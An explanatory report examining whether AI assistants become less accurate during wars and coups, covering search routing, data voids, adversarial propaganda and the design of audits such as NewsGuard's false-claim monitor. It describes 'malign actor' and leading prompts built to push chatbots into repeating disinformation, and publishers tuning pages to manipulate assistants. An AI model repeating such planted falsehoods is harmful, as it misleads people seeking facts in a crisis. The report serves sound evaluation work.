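# Do AI assistants become less accurate during geopolitical crises?

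## How assistants answer questions about events still unfolding

AI assistants, or chatbots, answer questions in ordinary prose using a large language model, a system trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. People use them for homework and computer code, and when a war or a coup breaks out, some also ask them what is happening. The answers are sometimes badly wrong, and news outlets report on the mistakes.

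Assistants can make more visible errors during a crisis without becoming less accurate. An assistant that gets one answer in twenty wrong will give ten times as many wrong answers on a day when ten times as many people ask, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. Journalists also have more reason to write about a false answer on a bombing than one on a film. Still, some features of how assistants work should make sudden events harder for them than settled ones, and a single example question can show most of these features. They matter mostly in a crisis period, meaning the days or weeks after a sudden war, strike, coup or attack, while reporters and officials are still establishing the basic facts.

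### Who asks, and how often

Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and xAI's Grok, which people can also use by tagging it in a post on the social network X. Some auditors have also tested Meta AI and Mistral's Le Chat.

The most regular figures on news use come from the Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. Its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that 10 percent of people use a chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7 percent in 2025. Among people under 35, the share is 16 percent. YouGov surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for the report. The UK has the lowest share, at 4 percent, while South Korea has reached 14 percent. Use did not grow in the United States, the UK, France or Germany.

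The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that only 1 percent of respondents call AI their main source of news. Of those who use chatbots for news, 35 percent use them to get the latest news, so roughly three or four people in a hundred do so in an ordinary week. A third of users ask a chatbot whether a news source is reliable, which may be the more sensitive request in a crisis.

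These figures describe habits, and the survey was conducted in late January 2026, before that year's Iran war began, so they don't measure how many people turn to an assistant on the night of an attack. The number who might do so is certainly larger than the number who regularly use AI for news. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) found that 24 percent of people used AI weekly to look for information, but only 6 percent used it for news. The companies could count crisis questions from their own logs, but they had not shared such data when Israel and Iran fought in June 2025, according to MPR News' *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts*. The same report says that researchers at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab had more than 100,000 posts to analyse from the first three days of that war in which X users tagged Grok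 with questions about the fighting.

The survey counts only standalone chatbots, not the AI summaries that now appear above many search results. According to the Reuters Institute, Google disables these summaries, called AI Overviews, for certain queries about breaking or developing stories and shows a row of news articles instead, although searches for background on the Iran war still brought up a summary.

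### One question, followed through an assistant

Suppose someone in December 2026 asks an assistant, "Was the port bombed last night?" Several ports may be in the news, and "last night" depends on where the person is. The model has no clock, so the operator has to supply the date along with the question. If the assistant fills in any of these details wrongly, its answer will be about the wrong port or the wrong night, even if it makes no other mistakes.

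Training leaves a model with a sort of memory of the text it learned from. The model has no training data from after its knowledge cutoff, which is usually months before anyone asks it a question. OpenAI's specification page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for that model. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), a page with the company's standing instructions for Claude Opus 5, gives the end of May 2026. Older models have earlier cutoffs. Anthropic still listed Claude Haiku 4.5 among its current models in July 2026, and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* dates that model's training data to July 2025. Two people using Claude on the same evening could therefore be using models whose training data ends about ten months apart.

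These models' training data contains nothing about an attack on a port last night. It covers only the port as it was before the cutoff, including its trade and perhaps a ceasefire that held in the spring. An answer from memory alone can therefore describe a quiet harbour, fluently and with no sign of doubt. The risk is greater if the war itself began after the cutoff, because the question then seems to rest on a false premise. Anthropic instructs Claude neither to confirm nor to deny claims about events after its cutoff that it cannot verify without a search, and to point the user to web search. Such an instruction lowers the risk, though a model may not follow it every time.

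What an assistant learned in training may also favour one side. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) suggests that warring parties' competing accounts could spread through many languages and so enter training text, but it does not trace any particular account that far.

Assistants can make up for stale memory through retrieval, which means fetching web pages or posts when a question is asked and giving them to the model as evidence. All the major assistants can do this, but most do not search for every question because a search costs money and makes the user wait. Search routing is the automatic decision about whether a question needs retrieval or can be answered from memory.

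According to Google's guide for developers who build on Gemini, the model analyses the prompt and determines whether a search could improve the answer. If so, it writes one or more search queries, runs them, processes the results and composes a reply with citations. ChatGPT "may choose to search the web based on what you ask", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, and users can also select search themselves.

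An early version of this mechanism was unusually visible in Google's developer service, which added search in 2024. Google warned that not every query needs a search, and it let developers set the threshold for running one on a scale from 0 to 1. The default was 0.3, The Decoder reported at the time, and the system answered questions that scored below the threshold from memory. Our question about the port is short and names no date, country or person, so it could be about last night's news or a novel. If a system wrongly treats it as a question that needs no search, it will answer without looking for the evidence.

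How today's assistants decide when to search the web is mostly unknown. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism in the Columbia Journalism Review, points out that the companies do not disclose their rules for this, which probably change often and differ between products. Anthropic publishes Claude's core instructions, but the guidelines for web search seem to be kept elsewhere. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Claude describing separate blocks of search and citation instructions outside the published text. A model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the published Opus 5 prompt, which has no detailed rule for when to search.

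The Tow Center mainly argues that people blame the training cutoff for errors caused by routing, the decision whether to search the web or answer from memory. If the cutoff were the cause, an assistant would be consistently out of date, but ChatGPT first denied the American capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 and then confirmed it two days later, far too soon for the model to have been retrained. The argument seems right, and it suggests a practical fix, since a company can't retrain a large model overnight but can change a routing rule. OpenAI already offers developers one interface in which the model chooses whether to search and another in which it always searches before replying. Users can also partly check whether an assistant has searched, because OpenAI's search tool links by default to the pages it draws on. An answer about last night's events that has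 no links quite possibly came from memory.

When an assistant searches the web to answer whether a port was bombed last night, the model first has to turn the question into search terms. The obvious ones, "port" and "bombed", will favour pages that already assert a bombing over a cautious local report of "an explosion near the docks". The search may also use a stored copy of the web. OpenAI lets developers choose between live access, which is the default, and cached results only, and a cache from yesterday afternoon would contain nothing about last night. Developers can also limit how much material from the results reaches the model, and a low limit suits a quick lookup better than a disputed event.

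After a search, the model may have to weigh a defence ministry's denial, a news agency report that cites residents, and several sites repeating one anonymous post. The companies publish little about how their models do this, and Google's guide has only a single line about processing and synthesising the results. A model could mistake six pages that copy one post for six independent confirmations, or a page about last year's attack on the same port for a report of the current one. Developers can restrict the sources in advance. OpenAI's tool, for example, accepts a list of up to 100 permitted websites or up to 100 blocked ones. A list of trusted outlets keeps out many unreliable pages, but it can also exclude the local paper that reported the story first.

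An assistant can distort sound evidence when it writes the answer. "The ministry said that it had struck the port" easily becomes "the port was struck", which drops the attribution the reader most needed. Companies also want assistants to be brief. Anthropic, for example, instructs Claude to ensure that "disclaimers and caveats are brief" and to spend most of the response on the main answer. This is sensible for nearly every question, but it works poorly when the caveat is most of what anyone knows. Citations help, but they often leave out some of the pages the model consulted. Errors in the written answer also tend to last, because people using chatbots for news most commonly ask follow-up questions, and the model draws on its earlier reply when it writes the next one.

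### What changes in the first hours

All of these errors are possible on a quiet Tuesday. A crisis changes the material that the assistant has to work with.

When a crisis breaks, thousands of people may search for a port that almost nobody looked up the day before, and there is very little for them to find. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) calls this a data void, meaning a topic on which searches return little or no reliable material and the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Golebiewski and boyd argued that most voids do no harm because nobody is looking, until something such as a breaking news event sends many people to the same search term at once. In 2019, they listed breaking news first among five types of void.

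They wrote about search engines, but an assistant with retrieval draws on the same web and has the same problem. It may even make the void harder to see. When a search engine finds nothing good, it shows odd results from unfamiliar sites, and a careful reader can tell that reliable information is lacking. An assistant may turn those same results into a smooth paragraph.

Reliable reports take time because a reporter has to reach the port or find a witness and then persuade an editor that the account holds up. People who want to mislead face no such delay. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalled how worried the two researchers had been that manipulators could build a conspiracy theory around breaking news before anyone with real knowledge could report on it. *How to detect information voids using longitudinal data*, a 2026 paper, gives that worry some empirical support.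 It compares the demand for information on a topic with the supply of posts and news articles about it, and associates voids with less credible content and more misinformation. Its real-world case was COVID-19 vaccines, where demand and supply shifted over months. It is plausible, but still a guess, that the link is as strong over a single night of bombing.

In a war, the belligerents are some of the fastest publishers. Each has an interest in promoting its own version of events, and some states publish propaganda in bulk, which may reach search results or training data. Emerson Brooking of the Digital Forensic Research Lab told NPR that AI-generated material had appeared in early Israeli public diplomacy over Gaza, and that Iran began publishing large amounts of its own when the two countries first exchanged fire in 2024. By mid-2025 the fakes had progressed from still images to video with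 sound. Reusing old footage takes even less effort, since a real explosion from another year needs only a new caption. An assistant that retrieves posts will retrieve this material along with the rest, and users may also upload such clips and ask whether they are genuine.

Assistants do not necessarily become less accurate during a crisis. The shortage of information about a major event ends quickly, and within a day or so the event may have more careful coverage than most subjects ever get. Many questions asked in calm weeks concern obscure subjects that have little coverage online and remain thinly covered. If scarce coverage causes errors, the risk should be greatest in the first hours and for details that few reporters can reach. It should shrink as reports arrive, even if nobody changes the assistant.

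Early reports change as investigators learn more. For example, officials might first announce that a missile strike killed forty people, and investigators might find three days later that debris from an intercepted missile started a fire that killed eleven. The first articles remain online, and an assistant may retrieve them a week later and repeat the death toll of forty.

Revisions of this kind also make it hard to say which answers were wrong. Grading an answer requires ground truth, meaning established facts to compare it with, and in the first hours there is often none. At two in the morning, "yes, a missile hit the port" was a fair summary of what officials had announced, but it turned out to be false. "There are unconfirmed reports of an explosion" was less informative and has held up better, but it would be a poor answer a week later. Anyone who grades the assistant afterwards needs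 to know what reliable reports existed when the question was asked, as well as what turned out to be true.

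## Stating the claim precisely and designing a test for it

The claim that assistants get worse in a crisis can mean two things. Users may get a larger share of wrong answers during a war than they did the week before, or the assistant may have become worse at answering the same kind of question. The first can happen without the second if people ask harder questions during the war. A larger share of wrong answers would justify a warning to users. But if assistants handle all breaking news equally badly, there is little reason for a policy that companies switch on only for wars, since the remedy should run all year.

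A testable form of the claim is that a fixed version of an assistant answers a smaller share of questions correctly during a crisis than it does on comparable questions outside one (its calm baseline). The drop should be at least as large as a threshold the testers chose beforehand. If the claim is that assistants get *predictably* worse, the drop has to appear in most crises.

An AI assistant could do more harm during a war even if its error rate stayed the same. *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (2026), a study of community responders in Sudan, found that war can make AI tools more valuable to them while making it harder for a person to check the output. Electricity and internet access also become scarcer.

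### What changes between a calm week and a crisis

Distribution shift is a difference between the questions and evidence a model was built or tested on and those it now receives. Let x be a question and y its correct answer. P(x) describes how often people ask each question, and P(y|x) describes how likely each possible answer to that question is to be correct.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) separates changes in P(x) from changes in P(y|x). In one example, a model trained on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job was 70 percent accurate there but only 61 percent accurate in Maryland. Maryland might have more of the kinds of people whose employment is hard to predict, which would be a change in P(x). Or people with the same characteristics might be more likely to have a job in Maryland, a change in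 P(y|x). Engineers may be able to deal with a change in P(x) by giving some of the old training data more weight, but they may need new data if P(y|x) has changed.

An assistant that searches the web also depends on the evidence it retrieves, which we can call e. The whole situation is then

P(x, y, e) = P(x) × P(y|x) × P(e|x, y).

The last term describes which pages a search returns, given the question and the truth. In good conditions, the pages depend heavily on the truth, so a search finds reports of a missile strike on the port only if there was one. In a data void, the search may return the same few unreliable pages whether or not the missile hit. When that happens, the pages provide almost no evidence about the right answer, however carefully the model reads them.

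A crisis changes all three terms. People ask about ports and airbases that few had looked up before, so P(x) changes. The right answer to "Is the airport open?" may change between Friday and Saturday, so P(y|x) changes. Search results also change, because reliable reports are scarce and the warring parties are publishing quickly.

The evidence is probably the most important of these for current assistants. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots about the day's news and sorted their 1,497 errors by cause. In 39 percent of the errors, the chatbot failed to find relevant material. In another 33 percent, it found a page on the right subject that gave different details. It misread the right page in only 3 percent. AI models did the sorting and often disagreed, so these shares are approximate, but the gap between the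 first two causes and misreading is very large.

Most research on drift, the gradual form of distribution shift, assumes that nobody is causing it on purpose, but in a war somebody may be. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) describes how adversarial drift differs from other drift for classifiers, which are models that sort items into categories. Only the malicious items change, and the adversary, who has studied the model in use, always tailors the changes to make that model fail.

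Much wartime propaganda fits this description only partly. A ministry that posts a false casualty figure wants to mislead people, and it would have posted the figure even if assistants didn't exist. The drift becomes adversarial in the strict sense when a publisher looks at what assistants answer and adjusts its pages until the assistants repeat the falsehood. With ordinary drift, an assistant that did well last month will probably do about as well next month, but when a publisher adapts, a good score may stay valid only until the publisher responds. An auditor who publishes the tested claims may help that publisher.

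Hostile changes are also hard to tell from real ones. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) points out that a system which treats everything unlike its training data as an attack can no longer adapt to real change. Assistants have the same problem with coups, because real and invented ones both conflict with training data that describes a stable government. An assistant that tends to reject such reports will deny some real coups, while one that accepts them easily will repeat some hoaxes.

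### Harder questions or worse answers

An assistant's overall accuracy is a weighted average:

accuracy = sum over question types of (share of questions × accuracy on that type).

Suppose that in a calm week 90 percent of questions are routine and an assistant gets 95 percent of those right. The other 10 percent are about breaking news, and it gets 65 percent of those right. Its overall accuracy is 0.90 × 95 + 0.10 × 65, or 92 percent. Then a war starts, and half of all questions are about breaking news.

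| | Routine questions | Breaking-news questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm week | 90% of questions, 95% right | 10% of questions, 65% right | 92% |
| Crisis, skill unchanged | 50% of questions, 95% right | 50% of questions, 65% right | 80% |
| Crisis, worse on breaking news | 50% of questions, 95% right | 50% of questions, 55% right | 75% |

If accuracy on breaking news also drops from 65 to 55 percent, overall accuracy falls by 17 points, from 92 to 75 percent. Twelve of those points come from the change in what people ask, and the other 5 come from the assistant getting worse at answering questions about breaking news.

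The 5-point figure depends on the mix of questions asked during the crisis. If only a tenth of questions were about breaking news, as in the calm week, the same drop in skill would lower accuracy by 1 point. Cai and colleagues compare the two periods on a shared mix, instead of choosing one period's mix, and give more weight to question types that are common in both. Each type's weight is proportional to p × q / (p + q), where p and q are its shares in the two periods. In this example, routine questions get about 79 percent of the weight and breaking news 21 percent, and accuracy falls by about 2 points.

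The same 10-point fall in accuracy on breaking-news questions could therefore lower overall accuracy by 1, 2 or 5 points, depending on what share of questions is about breaking news. It seems better to report the 10-point fall. Auditors can also measure it from outside, whereas only the companies know that share.

Cai and colleagues add that a comparison only works for cases that occur in both periods. "How many tankers are waiting outside the closed strait?" has no counterpart in a week when the strait is open, so if an assistant does badly on such questions, we can't tell whether it has become worse at them.

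The types also have to be fairly narrow, because many people in a crisis may ask questions that contain a mistake from a half-heard rumour. Suzgun and colleagues tested this kind of question by changing one detail in questions about real news. One question asked who the six survivors of an avalanche were, although the article had described only the nine people who died. Four chatbots answered 88 to 96 percent of the ordinary questions correctly, but their scores on the altered ones ranged from 19 percent for GPT-5 to 70 percent for Grok 4.

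The researchers wrote these questions to be misleading and tested only 100 per model, so the figures don't show how often ordinary users would get wrong answers. But the drop is so large that a modest rise in the share of mistaken questions could look like a decline in skill. If that share rose from 5 to 15 percent, and accuracy on those questions was 40 points lower than on other questions, overall accuracy would fall by 4 points.

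### Other explanations for bad answers in a war

The most obvious alternative to the crisis hypothesis is that assistants are less accurate on all breaking news. Suzgun and colleagues' study is the best available measure of this. It ran from 9 to 22 February 2026, ending six days before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Each day, a model turned articles from six BBC services in different languages into 150 multiple-choice questions with five options. Six chatbots answered with web search switched on, usually within a day of the article's publication. The questions covered subjects such as the location of Ukraine peace talks, an actor's cancer diagnosis and a car crash in Kanpur.

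The chatbots answered 88.1 percent of questions correctly on average, ranging from 69 percent for the small, old GPT-4o mini to 95.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. The daily average had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, close to the 1.1 points or so that chance alone would produce with 900 answers a day, so the chatbots were about equally accurate on each of the fourteen days. A fall of 5 points in one day would therefore have been very unusual in an ordinary fortnight.

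The multiple-choice format probably overstates how accurate the assistants are for real users, who don't supply five possible answers. When the researchers asked the same questions with and without the options on 6 April, accuracy was 87 percent with them and about 70 or 71 percent without. An auditor who found assistants getting 30 percent of open questions wrong during a war might therefore be seeing their normal error rate for detailed questions about the day's news. However, the BBC questions ask for very specific details, such as an exact figure or quotation, and people probably ask simpler questions on the night of an attack.

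AI assistants may also seem less accurate during wars only because their errors attract more scrutiny then. People post screenshots of answers because the answers are wrong, so a collection of screenshots can't give an error rate. A researcher can avoid this bias by fixing a sampling rule in advance, such as taking every tenth public question that users put to Grok, and applying the same rule in a calm week.

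A third possibility is that the answer key contains errors. Suppose 10 percent of the entries in a key written on the second day of a war later turn out to be false. An assistant that got everything right would score 90 percent. If the key for a calm week had no such errors, the assistant would seem to have lost 10 points in the crisis.

*When Benchmarks Age* (2025) documents a slower version of this problem in standard tests, where some stored answers are out of date and a model can lose marks for a correct current answer. Among the Qwen models in that study, the larger ones agreed more with current search results and less with the outdated answers. An outdated answer key can therefore lower the better models' scores the most, and during a war a key can become outdated in an afternoon.

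### A test that could separate them

Before a crisis begins, the testers should write down what will count as one, for example any interstate strike or attempted coup that at least three news agencies report. Otherwise they may end up choosing the crises in which assistants failed. They should also decide in advance how large a drop in accuracy would matter. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses a similar rule for models in general, where an expert sets the smallest group and the smallest change worth reporting before the analysis begins.

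The next step is to match questions about crises with questions about sudden events that are not political, such as earthquakes, train crashes and factory fires. These also produce confused early reports and changing death tolls. The main difference from a missile strike is that fewer people have a reason to lie about them. A question about the death toll of a strike could be paired with one about the death toll of a train crash. The two events should be equally recent and covered by about as many outlets. The two sets of questions should also match in language and in the proportion whose right answer is no. Otherwise, an assistant that tends to deny surprising events would do well on any set made up mostly of hoaxes.

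All the events must have happened after the models' knowledge cutoffs, but the published cutoff dates may not be exact. *LLMLagBench* (2025) offers a way to check them by asking a model 1,713 questions about unpredictable events from five years of news, such as the date of an actor's death, and looking for the point at which its accuracy suddenly drops.

The testers then have to keep the assistant the same throughout. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*, gave 12 models the same survey almost every day from July to November 2024. They found gradual drift and abrupt changes, some of which matched announced updates while others had no known explanation. A company might well change its assistant *because* a war has started, and the testers could then mistake the effect of the new settings for an effect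 of the war.

Cen and colleagues' survey included some questions whose answers should not depend on what was happening in the election. If the model's responses to these questions change, the model itself has probably changed. A crisis test could include fifty such questions in every round.

An assistant's accuracy depends on its search system as well as its model. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tested models on recent news questions that required several searches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 82 percent right with the researchers' own search tool and 40 percent with Anthropic's official one, while GPT-5.2 got 74 percent with the researchers' tool and 90 percent with OpenAI's. These differences are much larger than most plausible effects of a crisis. Testers should therefore record the search tool and its settings. Ideally, they should also run a fixed version through the developer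 service, to see whether the crisis itself made answers worse, and test the public app, to see what people were told.

Each assistant should get the same question 1 hour, 6 hours, 1 day and 1 week after an event begins, in a new conversation each time so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. Errors caused by scarce reporting should become less common over that week, while those caused by propaganda may decline more slowly, or even increase between the first hour and the first day as false pages accumulate.

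More information doesn't always help a model. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) gave some small models either the latest news item on a question or the whole sequence of items. The full sequence did not consistently improve the models' revisions and often made them worse. Current assistants are much stronger than those models, but the result is a reason to measure any recovery in accuracy rather than assume it.

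Asking several assistants at once also helps. *TiEBe* (2025), which tests models' recall of world events by year, presents its results so that readers can distinguish between a year that is hard for every model and a decline in one model. In a crisis test, if every assistant gets a question wrong at 6 hours, that suggests a shortage of evidence, whereas if only one does, the problem is more likely to be in that product.

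Every answer then needs two scores, one against what reliable outlets had reported at the time and one against what investigators had established weeks later. Testers have to save copies of the news pages at each time point, because outlets often rewrite articles without changing the URL.

The two scores will sometimes differ. An accurate report of an early death toll may do well only on the first, and a lucky guess only on the second. When Zhang and colleagues switched off web access and asked which American agency had struck a dock in Venezuela, several models correctly guessed the CIA, apparently by reasoning from the agency's history. A similar guess about a new war could easily be wrong, so it shouldn't earn the same credit as an answer backed by evidence.

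Non-responses, in which the assistant declines to answer or says it has no information, need a separate count because the way they are scored can change which assistant ranks higher. Suppose one assistant gives 70 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 20 non-responses, while another gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. If non-responses count as failures, the first assistant fails 30 percent of the time and the second 20 percent. If testers leave them out, the first is wrong in 12.5 percent of its answers and the second in 20 percent. Suzgun and colleagues counted "I could not find" as incorrect in their open-ended test. That is reasonable when the BBC has already published the answer, but in the first hour of a war, that reply may be the best one available.

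The final step is a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest:

effect = (crisis topic during − crisis topic before) − (comparison topic during − comparison topic before).

Suppose an assistant's accuracy on news about Iran falls from 85 percent in the two weeks before a war to 74 percent in the two weeks after it starts. Over the same period, its accuracy on accidents and natural disasters falls from 88 to 84 percent. The effect of the crisis is −11 − (−4), or −7 percentage points. The 4 points that both groups lost may come from a faulty update or a busy search service, so the effect excludes them.

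A before-and-after comparison would be risky, because scores change over time even when the model stays the same. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested two GPT-5.6 models on material from different years. On later material, both models did better at answering news questions but worse at predicting scientific citations. Thomas and colleagues also found that, on a coding benchmark, the error in predicting next month's score more than doubled when the latest available result was twelve months old instead of one. A baseline from a calm period the previous year is therefore not good enough.

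The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if there had been no war. That may be false, because a big war takes reporters away from other stories. The comparison topics may then get less coverage and accuracy on them may fall too, so the calculation would understate the effect of the crisis. Testers can partly check the assumption by running the same comparison between two calm fortnights, where the result should be close to zero.

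### Why to count claims and not responses

An audit can produce many responses from only a few claims. If auditors choose 10 false claims about a war, write 3 questions about each and put them to 10 assistants, they get 300 responses. But the 30 responses about any one claim are likely to be similar. Most assistants will find the debunking if a fact-checking site has published one, and many will answer wrongly if no reliable page exists. NewsGuard's audits have this kind of structure, with several prompts for each false claim.

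Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of responses per claim, and ρ (rho) measures how similar responses about the same claim are. It ranges from 0, if they are no more alike than responses about different claims, to 1, if they all succeed or fail together. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the number of independent responses that would carry the same information.

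With 30 responses per claim and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.3, or 9.7, so the 300 responses are worth about 31 independent ones. If the assistants repeated a falsehood in 30 percent of responses, treating all 300 as independent would give a margin of error of about 5 points, but the corrected margin is about 16. A rise from 30 to 40 percent between two such audits could easily be due to chance. The ρ of 0.3 is only an example, and an auditor would have to estimate the real value from the results.

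Asking more questions about the same 10 claims hardly helps. Even an unlimited number of responses would be equivalent to no more than 10 / 0.3, or about 33, independent ones. If the auditors instead collected 3 responses on each of 100 claims, they would still have 300 responses, but the design effect would be 1.6, making them equivalent to about 188 independent ones. The claim should therefore be the unit of analysis, and an auditor should calculate a score for each claim before comparing the claims.

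The same reasoning applies to whole events. Testers can learn a good deal about one war from five hundred claims about it, but the results may not apply to other crises. The government may have shut down the internet, or the local press may have been unusually strong. To show that assistants get *predictably* worse, testers need several crises, and they should report how much the effect varies between them.

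If accuracy is around 80 percent, the testers need about 500 independent answers in each of the four groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference-in-differences of 10 points. With 3 responses per claim and a ρ of 0.3, that means about 270 claims per group. This is feasible. Suzgun and colleagues produced 2,100 questions in two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that building a set of more than 1,000 questions and answers cost $700. Grading is harder, because someone has to decide what was knowable at a particular time, such as six in the morning on the first day of a war.

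### The nearest existing designs

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, came closest to a test of this kind. They followed the start of the 2026 Iran war at 11 time points, from 27 February to 6 March. At each point they gave five models the news published so far and asked what would happen next. The number of available articles grew from 158 to 1,787, but the oldest ones dropped out once the text reached a fixed limit. They asked 42 questions whose answers they could check later, such as whether Iran would retaliate or whether Britain would join the war. Each model answered each question once, with a probability.

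Each score is 1 minus the average gap between the model's probability and the outcome, not a percentage of correct answers. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A model that gave an 80 percent chance to an event that happened would score 0.80 on that question. A model that gave 50 percent every time would score 0.50 overall.

| Theme | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
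| Initial outbreak | 13 | 0.74 |
| Spread to other countries and new kinds of target | 13 | 0.67 |
| Economic effects | 9 | 0.79 |
| Political signals and leadership | 7 | 0.67 |
| All questions | 42 | 0.72 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models were more reliable on economic and logistical matters than on ambiguous politics. This is plausible, but the scores are only weak evidence for it. Average scores on single questions ranged from 0.18 to above 0.9, so changing one or two questions could have noticeably changed a theme's score. Some of the economic questions were also easy, such as whether countries that import energy would look for other suppliers after Qatar stopped producing gas. The models scored lowest on whether Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments, which they rated as much too likely.

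This way of scoring also rewards exaggerated confidence. If a model estimates that an event has a 70 percent chance, its expected score is better if it reports 100 percent. Li and colleagues note that confident models may look better for this reason, and they warn against using the scores to rank models. They also treat their answer key as provisional. They marked an event as not having occurred if it had not happened by the time they wrote, and allowed at least a week for each question.

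The study tests forecasting from news that the researchers supplied, not whether an assistant can say what has already happened when search results include propaganda. The articles came from about a dozen established outlets, including Reuters, the BBC and Al Jazeera. The models did no searching, which is the step where most errors occurred in Suzgun and colleagues' study. The study also has no baseline from a calm period, so we can't tell from a score of 0.72 whether the models did worse than usual.

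Still, a crisis test should fix the evidence at each time point, as this study tried to do, but more carefully. One published answer includes later information. When asked at the second time point, 28 February, whether Iran would retaliate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 referred to Iranian strikes from the next time point. It also named Mojtaba Khamenei as the new supreme leader, a development the study's timeline dates to 3 March. The model can't have learned this in training. Most likely, an outlet kept updating an article after publishing it, and the researchers collected the later text. Saving a copy of each page at the time would prevent this.

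The daily news benchmarks, by contrast, test whether assistants can find and report facts, but they mostly avoid facts that are still in dispute. To make grading reliable, Zhang and colleagues told the model that wrote their questions to leave out any whose answers might change over time. They are working on a version for events that are still unfolding. Until that exists, a high score on their benchmark is weak evidence of accuracy on the first day of a war, when the answers to many of the important questions might still change.

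Suzgun and colleagues unintentionally ran something close to a before-and-after comparison. On 6 April, more than five weeks after the first strikes on Iran, they tested the same six chatbots as in February. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 86.9 percent, compared with 88.1 percent in February. The difference is within the normal variation between days, and a few of the April results were missing. The April questions also covered all of that day's news, and the test came long after the first hours of the war. But the researchers have released their questions and the chatbots' answers, so anyone could compare the February questions on armed conflict with the rest and see whether the chatbots were already less accurate on them in a calm fortnight.

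## What repeated audits of assistants have found

No published study seems to have asked the same assistant matched questions during a war and in a calm week. The closest substitute is an audit repeated every month or quarter, since one round may fall during a war. A repeated audit also produces an error rate, unlike a list of errors such as the 39 that Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, logged in the first five months of a trial in 2026.

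NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites and catalogues false claims, has repeatedly audited AI assistants since July 2024. It sells its data to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that their products need better data.

### Ten false claims, three ways of asking

In each round, NewsGuard's analysts normally choose ten false claims that are spreading online and write three prompts about each (NewsGuard, 2024). A neutral prompt asks for the facts. A leading prompt assumes the claim is true and asks for more details. A "malign actor" prompt is meant to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, for example by asking it to turn the claim into a social media post.

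Each chatbot gets 30 prompts, and the analysts sort its responses into three groups: debunks, which refute the false claim; non-responses, which give only a generic statement; and responses that repeat the claim. The false-claim rate is the share of responses in the third group. A response that repeats the claim but advises caution still counts as false, which is a strict rule for the first hours of a crisis.

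In the first round, 10 chatbots gave 300 responses: 90 repeated a falsehood, 122 debunked it and 88 were non-responses. The worst chatbot repeated false claims 70 percent of the time and the best less than 7 percent, so the average describes few of them well.

Prompt wording matters about as much as the choice of chatbot. In April 2026 NewsGuard tested Mistral's Le Chat on ten false claims about the Iran war that came from Russian, Iranian and Chinese sources, including an invented typhus outbreak on a French aircraft carrier. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation*, Le Chat repeated the claims in 10 percent of its responses to neutral prompts, 60 percent to leading prompts and 80 percent to malicious ones. The average was 50 percent in English and slightly higher in French.

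At least with Le Chat, users who asked whether a rumour was true were much less likely to get a false answer than the average suggests. Suzgun and colleagues found a similar weakness to false premises when they altered news questions to include one. GPT-5 accepted the premise 64 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 20 percent. Two-thirds of the prompts in NewsGuard's monitor either assume the falsehood or ask for propaganda, so its results are better read as a stress test than as an estimate of what ordinary users see.

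### The month of the Israel–Iran war

NewsGuard published monthly results under similar titles, starting with *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024), and had moved to quarterly reports by 2026. The table gives the overall results of the main rounds. Dashes mark figures missing from NewsGuard's public summaries.

| Audit | Chatbots | False claims | Non-responses | Debunks |
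|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 10 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| September 2024 | 10 | 18% | 20.33% | 61.66% |
| October 2024 | 10 | 24.67% | 21.67% | 53.67% |
| November 2024 | 10 | 26.67% | 17.67% | 55.67% |
| December 2024 | 10 | 40.33% | 21.67% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 11 | 28.49% | 11.51% | 60% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | 11 | more than 28% | – | – |
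| May 2026 | 11 | – | – | – |

Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, counted 94 false responses, 38 non-responses and 198 debunks in June 2025, when Israel and Iran went to war. They blamed a surge of breaking news, in which reliable information was "often scarce or delayed" compared with false claims.

That explanation is reasonable, but the audits provide little evidence for it. The false-claim rate was higher in December 2024 and August 2025 than in June 2025, the month of the war, and it was about the same in July 2024. The share of debunks in June 2025 was also the third highest of the eight rounds with full figures.

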